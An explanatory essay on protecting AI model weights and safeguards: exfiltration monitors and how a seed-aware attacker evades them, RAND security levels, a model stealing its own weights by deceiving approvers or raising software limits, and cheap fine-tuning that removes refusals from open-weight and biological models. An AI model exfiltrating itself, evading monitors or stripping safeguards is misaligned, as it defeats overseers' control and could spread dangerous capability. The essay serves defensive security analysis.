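An attacker who didn't know the seed set off the alarm in every trial, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Honest traffic never set it off. Knowing the seed let the attacker make the changes look more like normal variation. The researchers tested this stronger attacker at three rates of leakage on each of the four models, monitoring 250 answers. They always caught the attacker in three of these twelve tests, sometimes in another three, and never in the remaining six.

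They also tested the 2025 rule for suspicious words as an immediate alarm. It went off for nearly every stream of honest answers and never for the attacker without the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to turn their rule into an alarm, so this result counts against only one way of using it. But their figure of 200 days assumes that the owner can tell when a thief exceeds the limit, and an owner would soon ignore an alarm that goes off constantly.

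The missed leaks are a limited threat to a file as large as the weights because they are slow. The fastest undetected leak carried about 0.03 bits per token on the same 30-billion-parameter model that Rinberg and colleagues had used. If a token averages four characters, that is about 0.1% of the traffic. At 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, stealing the 1-terabyte model at this rate would take almost three years, or about 66 days if the weights were compressed 16-fold.

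Slowing a leak does not protect small secrets, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept. At 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,400 tokens, or around 30 answers of the length in the tests. A thief who already had an encrypted backup of the weights would need only that key. A company's methods for building its models can be small too. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, some can be passed on through "a brief conversation or an observed screen".

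An owner could keep the seed away from the server that writes the answers, for example by moving the random choices to an isolated machine. The attacker would then be in the position where the new method always detected the attack. But Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues do not assume that the seed would stay secret once an attacker controlled the whole server.

### Which attackers are in scope

RAND sorts attacks into five categories by the attacker's money, skill, staff, equipment and existing access. It defines a security level for each category, which should stop most attacks in that category and the ones below it.

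| Security level | Strongest attacks it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Moderate or untargeted efforts by professional hackers |
| SL3 | Attacks by criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies or insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups, of which the top countries can run more than 100 a year |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

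Output limits first appear at SL3, as one of several ways to let researchers work with the weights without being able to copy them. RAND suggests letting researchers run any code on a secured machine whose total output per year is limited to, for example, less than 1% of the size of the weights. SL4 requires hardware to enforce the output limits, because attackers at that level may be able to change the software. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

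A limit for each person is weaker than a limit on the total. RAND also mentions allowing each of perhaps 50 approved researchers 1 gigabyte a month. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to take a 1-terabyte model, or about 5 years with 16-fold compression. If all 50 worked together, or if an intruder took over all their accounts, stealing the compressed model would take 38 days.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a set of protections that includes the company's egress limits. Anthropic's 2025 policy required these protections to be strong against non-state attackers. The requirement did not cover state programs that target the company specifically, or about ten other groups with comparable resources.

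Until May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. That month it also excluded all other insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated insiders", whom its policy defined as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that change. The company was mainly worried that large numbers of people would use a model without safeguards to help them make weapons, such as biological ones. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than a theft, and that the few employees able to steal the weights made little difference to the risk. The first point is reasonable, but the second is weaker, because a single employee who put the weights online would give everybody a model without safeguards.

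Leaving an attacker out of the policy doesn't prevent that attacker from trying, as with the NRC's design basis threat. Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, no longer lists which attackers are in scope. It recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for the whole industry once models can do the work of a top research team or replace scarce weapons experts. Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations on its own, but it promises to complete research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers.

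### AI labor as a resource for attackers

When RAND described its attackers in 2024, their skill and labor came mostly from people. AI models can now do part of that work. Suppose a break-in takes ten specialists six months. At $200,000 a year each, they cost $1 million. If AI agents do nine-tenths of the work at little cost, one specialist can do the rest for $100,000. Many more people could then afford an equally strong attack.

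Evidence from 2026 suggests that this is happening, though it doesn't show how much human labor AI replaces. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking and found attackers using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. It concluded that the usual ways of telling high-risk attackers from low-risk ones no longer work as well, because AI can link many stages of an attack. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) also finds that AI adds more danger by helping throughout an attack than by writing code to exploit individual weaknesses.

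Companies' tests of their own models support the same conclusion. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's review of Anthropic's report, found that hacking ability accounted for more of the report's changes than anything else and also affected its appendix on weight security.

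RAND's categories remain useful if they describe attacks instead of attackers. RAND says that each category's name is only an example of who might belong to it, and that the category depends on the resources behind the operation. A small criminal group that uses AI to match the abilities of a state hacking team therefore belongs in the same category as that team. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, expects AI models to increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources. A policy that excludes states because few of them would attack may then also exclude attacks that many other groups can carry out.

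Cost is a poor guide to what states can do. RAND points out that someone might estimate the cost of a way to break into a web browser at $500,000, but a state that already has one can reuse it for much less.

AI labor helps an attacker reach the servers, but it doesn't make the connection faster. AI labor could shorten a theft by finding better compression or by hiding the traffic more skillfully. It could also help the owner. Anthropic plans to collect records of all its important AI development work and have AI search them for security threats, which should raise p.

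### Routes around the connection

An egress limit has no effect on a thief who carries the weights out of the building. A portable drive the size of a phone can hold a terabyte, and with 16-fold compression the weights would fit on an ordinary memory stick. Brown et al. and Rinberg et al. both exclude physical theft from their calculations.

RAND lists 38 ways to attack weights, in nine categories that include bribery, extortion, armed break-ins and equipment that suppliers have tampered with. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. RAND warns that strong protection against one category doesn't make up for a gap in another, so strict limits on outgoing data do little for a company with poorly guarded server rooms. An attacker can also get around the limit by using a model's answers to copy its abilities.

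RAND's experts agreed on few subjects, but they agreed that employees are a significant danger and that companies should make serious efforts to counter it. A dishonest employee may have permission to handle the weights, know which alarms exist or be able to change the limit. RAND therefore recommends that at SL3 even authorized staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and that guards search the premises for unauthorized devices. At SL4, it recommends that nobody be allowed to bring devices near the machines that store the weights.

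The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could be secure only if that number was in the low tens, while others thought cutting it that far was unnecessary or impractical.

Every extra copy of the weights needs the same protection. RAND recommends keeping the weights in a few central locations, because a thief will choose the least protected copy, perhaps a forgotten backup or one on a researcher's test server. A company that runs its model in other companies' data centers also depends on their guards and staff.

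### When the model is the attacker

A model that works as an agent inside the company that built it might also be able to reach its own weights and try to steal them by sending a copy elsewhere. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that Claude Opus 4.6 did not pose a significant risk of acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, but the report still includes a section on weight security.

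Most defenses become less reliable as the attacker becomes more intelligent. A clever model might find an unknown weakness or persuade an employee to help. But intelligence doesn't increase the amount of data that can pass through an egress limit. If hardware limits a connection to 10 gigabytes a year, even a very intelligent attacker can't send more than that through the connection.

Checking answers against a trusted copy of the model detects a server that alters them, but not a model that puts its own weights into an answer. The trusted copy would give the same answer, so the two would match. Rinberg and colleagues say their method does not cover this case.

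Only the limit on total traffic then remains, so it has to be much lower. A thief who could use a tenth of the traffic, as Brown and colleagues assume, would need 15 hours to steal the 1-terabyte model with 16-fold compression and 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day. If the limit were 1% of the size of the weights per year, as RAND suggests for researchers' machines, the theft would take more than six years even if the model could use all the traffic. A company can't serve millions of customers within such a limit, but it may be able to apply one to the internal machines where an AI agent could reach the weights.

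A very capable model might weaken even that limit by compressing its weights better than anyone has so far. At 160-fold compression, the transfer would take about seven and a half months instead of six years. The owner can prepare by assuming a much smaller file than anyone has yet produced.

The model must also be unable to change the limit. If software sets the limit, a model that helps write or review the company's code might be able to raise it, which is a strong reason to enforce it in hardware. Companies also have to move weights deliberately, for example when they open a new data center. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each such copy. A model that could deceive or convincingly imitate those people could get approval to send out its weights, however low the ordinary limit was.

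## Retraining open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Researchers can study these open-weight models and companies can run them on their own computers, but the developer gives up every limit that depends on controlling access. As with stolen weights, nobody can limit an attacker's attempts, and the developer can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

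An attacker who has the weights can also change them by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on new examples. The load on the model's safeguards is then the amount of fine-tuning, measured in tokens of text or in steps. A step is one small adjustment to the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. Only the cost of computing, data and expertise limits how many steps an attacker can take.

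### How fine-tuning removes safeguards

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after pretraining, when it has already learned from its training text. Refusal training changes how the model responds but leaves most of that knowledge in place, so retraining the model on a small number of examples in which it complies can undo the refusals. Separate programs that check questions and answers offer even less protection, because an attacker can choose not to run them.

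Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred steps, and often fewer. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that papers on new defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers broke the best defenses in several hundred.

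One reason for the gap is that fine-tuning has many settings, such as how much each step changes the weights, and a developer who tests only a few may miss the ones that make an attack succeed. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and tried 40 settings for each combination. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, depending on how willing, specific and convincing they were. For every model, at least one attack pushed this score above 0.74 while lowering the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. Five of the 21 had special defenses, most of them designed to resist attacks of this kind.

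### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. They removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, or roughly 8% of the documents. In one test, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of those it flagged were harmless. A milder filter used a small AI model to keep some of the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

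The researchers tested the models on biology that is related to biological weapons but not dangerous in itself. When the models could not compare the possible answers, the strictly filtered model scored 24%, about the same as guessing, and an unfiltered model scored 36%. The two models had about equal general knowledge.

The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on about 24,000 scientific papers on the missing subjects, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by earlier methods. An attacker has to train the missing knowledge into a filtered model, whereas a model trained only to refuse still contains it. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles, which quickly undid one of the best earlier defenses, had no effect on the filtered models.

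The filtered models could still use information they were given, and did well when a question came with the summary of a paper that contained the answer. A further defense, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves. That is a fair point about single facts, but a more capable model might help a novice combine and understand many papers.

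Other experiments also support filtering. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used filtering to cut a model's accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% relative to guessing, without harming its useful abilities. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents and found that filtering became more effective as models grew.

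### The price of 10,000 steps

A margin of 10,000 steps sounds large, but an attacker pays for computing, not for steps. Training takes about

6 × parameters × tokens

operations. Each token needs about two operations per parameter to run through the model and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For 6.9 billion parameters and 300 million tokens, the total is about 1.2 × 10^19 operations.

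An H100, a common data center chip, can perform up to about 10^15 operations a second, of which training might use 4 × 10^14. At that rate, the retraining takes one chip just under nine hours and costs about $35 at $4 an hour.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) use the running times that O'Brien and colleagues reported to reach a similar estimate of about 10 hours on a newer chip, or $50. They treat 10,000 steps of retraining as enough to restore the lost knowledge, whereas O'Brien and colleagues say their models resisted that many. If the models could resist somewhat more, the cost would rise in proportion.

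Both estimates assume that the attacker already has suitable text and working software and chooses good settings on the first try. Someone who had to try 40 settings, as Hossain and colleagues did, would pay about $1,400. By the same calculation, 300 steps against an earlier defense cost about $1. Filtering therefore multiplied the attacker's computing bill by more than 30, but the bill was still less than the price of a cheap laptop. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more.

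### Data and expertise

O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be a bigger obstacle than computing. The collection of papers they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on something similar, about a thousand times the computing bill. But somebody has to pay for a data set only once, and anyone with a copy can use it on every later model. If the information is already public, the attacker pays only for collecting it.

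Much of the data for biological AI models is public. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, trained it on DNA sequences but left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned the model on 110 of the missing viral genomes. On one prediction task relevant to misuse, involving a virus the model had never seen, its score rose from no better than chance (0.5) to 0.59. An existing tool built for that task scored 0.8, so the attack partly worked but gave an attacker nothing better than what was already available.

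*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from a set of tests called BioRiskEval. In the easiest case, less than one hour of fine-tuning on an H100 restored what the filter had removed from Evo 2. In a harder case, about 29 hours ($116 at $4 an hour) closed much of the gap with unfiltered models, though Evo 2's predictions were still weak. The gains carried over well to close relatives of the viruses in the new data but poorly to more distant ones, so an attacker needs data on viruses closely related to the target. Wei and colleagues also found useful signals in Evo 2's internal calculations before any fine-tuning, so the filter had not removed everything.

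Retraining a model also used to require expertise. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes a test in which one of the three repeated the fine-tuning of Evo 2 in March 2026 with the help of an AI coding agent. She had worked as an AI engineer but had no experience in biology. The work took a weekend and about $760, and the agent never refused. The earlier researchers had deliberately withheld their data, but the agent collected the data itself from public sources.

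The comparison with the earlier work isn't exact, because she could use software that other researchers had published in the meantime. The retrained model's improvement on viruses it had not been trained on was also not statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues think Evo 2 itself poses little danger. Still, a coding agent did most of the work that would once have required a specialist, so a safeguard that depends on specialists being scarce will weaken as agents improve.

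### Does the cost grow with the model?

In a study published by the UK AI Security Institute in October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues tested how the effects of filtering and retraining change with model size. They trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without data on viral proteins. Filtering out this data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, with larger models affected more, but hardly changed their performance on other tasks. Retraining on the missing data then restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, retraining took 12 to 20 hours on an H100, cost $47 to $79, and used less than 0.5% of the computing needed for its original training.

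The cost rose with model size, so Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. It would rise faster if larger models also need more tokens. The largest open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). The table applies the same formula, chip speed and price to a model of that size. The figures are illustrative, since nobody has tested a filter on a model that large.

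| Parameters | Retraining tokens | Hours on one chip | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion | 300 million | 9 | $35 |
| 2.8 trillion | 300 million | 3,500 | $14,000 |
| 2.8 trillion | 3 billion | 35,000 | $140,000 |
| 2.8 trillion | 120 billion | 1.4 million | $5.6 million |

The 120 billion token figure assumes that the number of tokens needed grows as fast as the number of parameters, and most criminals couldn't afford that much training. The protein models give little reason to expect such fast growth. Between the two largest, the number of parameters more than quadrupled, but the number of tokens needed rose by less than half. The cost could also be lower than the table suggests, because very large models usually use only some of their parameters for each token. But a model of this size doesn't fit on one chip, so the attacker would have to rent many at once and know how to run them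 together.

Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and they did not look for attacks that need fewer resources than fine-tuning. They measured predictions about viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. Their result is good evidence that filtering can be selective and that its safety margin against an attacker with the right data is small.

A developer can instead assume that retraining will succeed and test the result before release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI did this for its open-weight model gpt-oss. The company trained the model to be as capable as possible at biology and compared it with models that people could already use. This test measures what an attacker would gain by removing the safeguards, so the developer doesn't have to guess whether they will hold, but it doesn't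 limit the attacker.

### Rebuilding restricted tools

Some developers keep the weights of a biological tool private and publish only a paper about it. An attacker may then try to build a copy. Another study that the UK AI Security Institute published in October, *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), gave four AI coding agents the training data for three published tools, 12 hours on one chip, and either the abstract or the full text of the tool's paper. The agents had no internet access.

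The agents reproduced selected functions of the two simpler tools, one of which has never been public. The best attempts matched or beat the originals on the main measure, though the agents had aimed at that measure and may have done worse on others. No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool. One got high scores on it by returning near copies of known protein structures instead of designing new ones. The average attempt cost $13 to $31, depending on the tool.

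The failure on the complex tool may not last. The tool's developers' own training program also failed when the researchers ran it for 12 hours on the same kind of chip, so the agents may have lacked computing power more than skill. The agents may have succeeded on the two public tools partly from memory, since they could have seen both during their own training, and the researchers found signs of this for one of them.

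Keeping the method's details secret offered little protection. For the tool of medium complexity, agents with the full paper averaged 92% of the original's score, and agents with only the abstract averaged 84%. For the other two tools, having the full paper made no clear difference.

However, all of the agents received ready-to-use data, which can cost far more than computing. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 on today's chips. The public database it learned from took decades and about $12 billion to build. An attacker can download that database for free, but needing a new and dangerous data set could be a real obstacle if its owners shared it only with approved researchers. Both of the institute's studies point toward such limits on access to data.

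### Training a frontier model from scratch

Only rich states and the largest companies can afford to train a leading general-purpose model from scratch, which rules out terrorist groups and criminal gangs. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs of 2026 use about 3 × 10^26 operations, some 24 million times as many as the retraining that O'Brien and colleagues tested. At the same speed and price as before, such a run would take about 200 million chip-hours and cost about $830 million, though a company that owns its chips would pay less. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI programs, puts the cost of a leading training program at hundreds of millions of dollars.

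*Sovereign by necessity?* cites estimates that the cost of the final training run for the newest models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and will pass $1 billion by 2027. But an attacker needs only a model that is good enough to do harm, and the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls over time. The same paper estimates that reproducing a 2023 model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train would cost only single-digit millions in 2026.

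If that means a tenfold drop in three years, a model that costs $500 million today would cost $50 million in 2029 and $5 million in 2032. The estimate is very rough, since "tens of millions" and "single-digit millions" could mean anything from a twofold to a ninetyfold drop. Like the price of breaking an old encryption key, this cost will eventually fall within attackers' budgets, though for most attackers that is probably several years away.

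### How far open models trail closed ones

An attacker doesn't have to wait for training to become cheap if someone else pays for it and publishes the weights. The protection then lasts only as long as open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose owners keep the weights private. Several groups measured this lag in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute compared hacking abilities. The research group Epoch AI measured general ability in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) and hacking in a study listed under *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 tests of various abilities.

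| Measurement | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

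The longer lag on private tests is probably more accurate, because developers can train on public questions, even by accident. The groups disagree about the trend, but none of the estimates is longer than ten months. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its account open models are catching up. Epoch AI found that the general lag had widened slightly since October 2025.

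Falling prices would take years to erode the cost barrier to training a model, but a developer can remove it within a year by publishing a comparable model. An attacker who could never raise $500 million can download that model and, if it has safeguards, remove them for perhaps thousands of dollars. How long the cost of training protects anyone depends mostly on how soon one of the few companies that can afford to train such models chooses to release one.

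### What chip export rules add

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, particularly to China. These rules can limit training from scratch, which takes many chips. Performing 3 × 10^26 operations in 100 days at the speed assumed above requires about 87,000 chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, which makes it hard to buy or run in secret.

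Retraining needs far fewer chips. In one night, a single chip could retrain the model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data, and 100 chips could retrain a model the size of Kimi K3 on the same 300 million tokens in a day and a half. An attacker can rent 100 chips, so export rules don't usefully limit the removal of safeguards.

The rules may still delay the release of powerful open-weight models, since several of the leading ones come from Chinese companies. If a chip shortage makes those companies take six months longer to produce a model, everyone else can download it only six months later. That effect could weaken, because *Sovereign by necessity?* suggests that power, money and data are replacing chip supply as the main limits on training. It also ends once the weights are online, because downloading them requires no export license.
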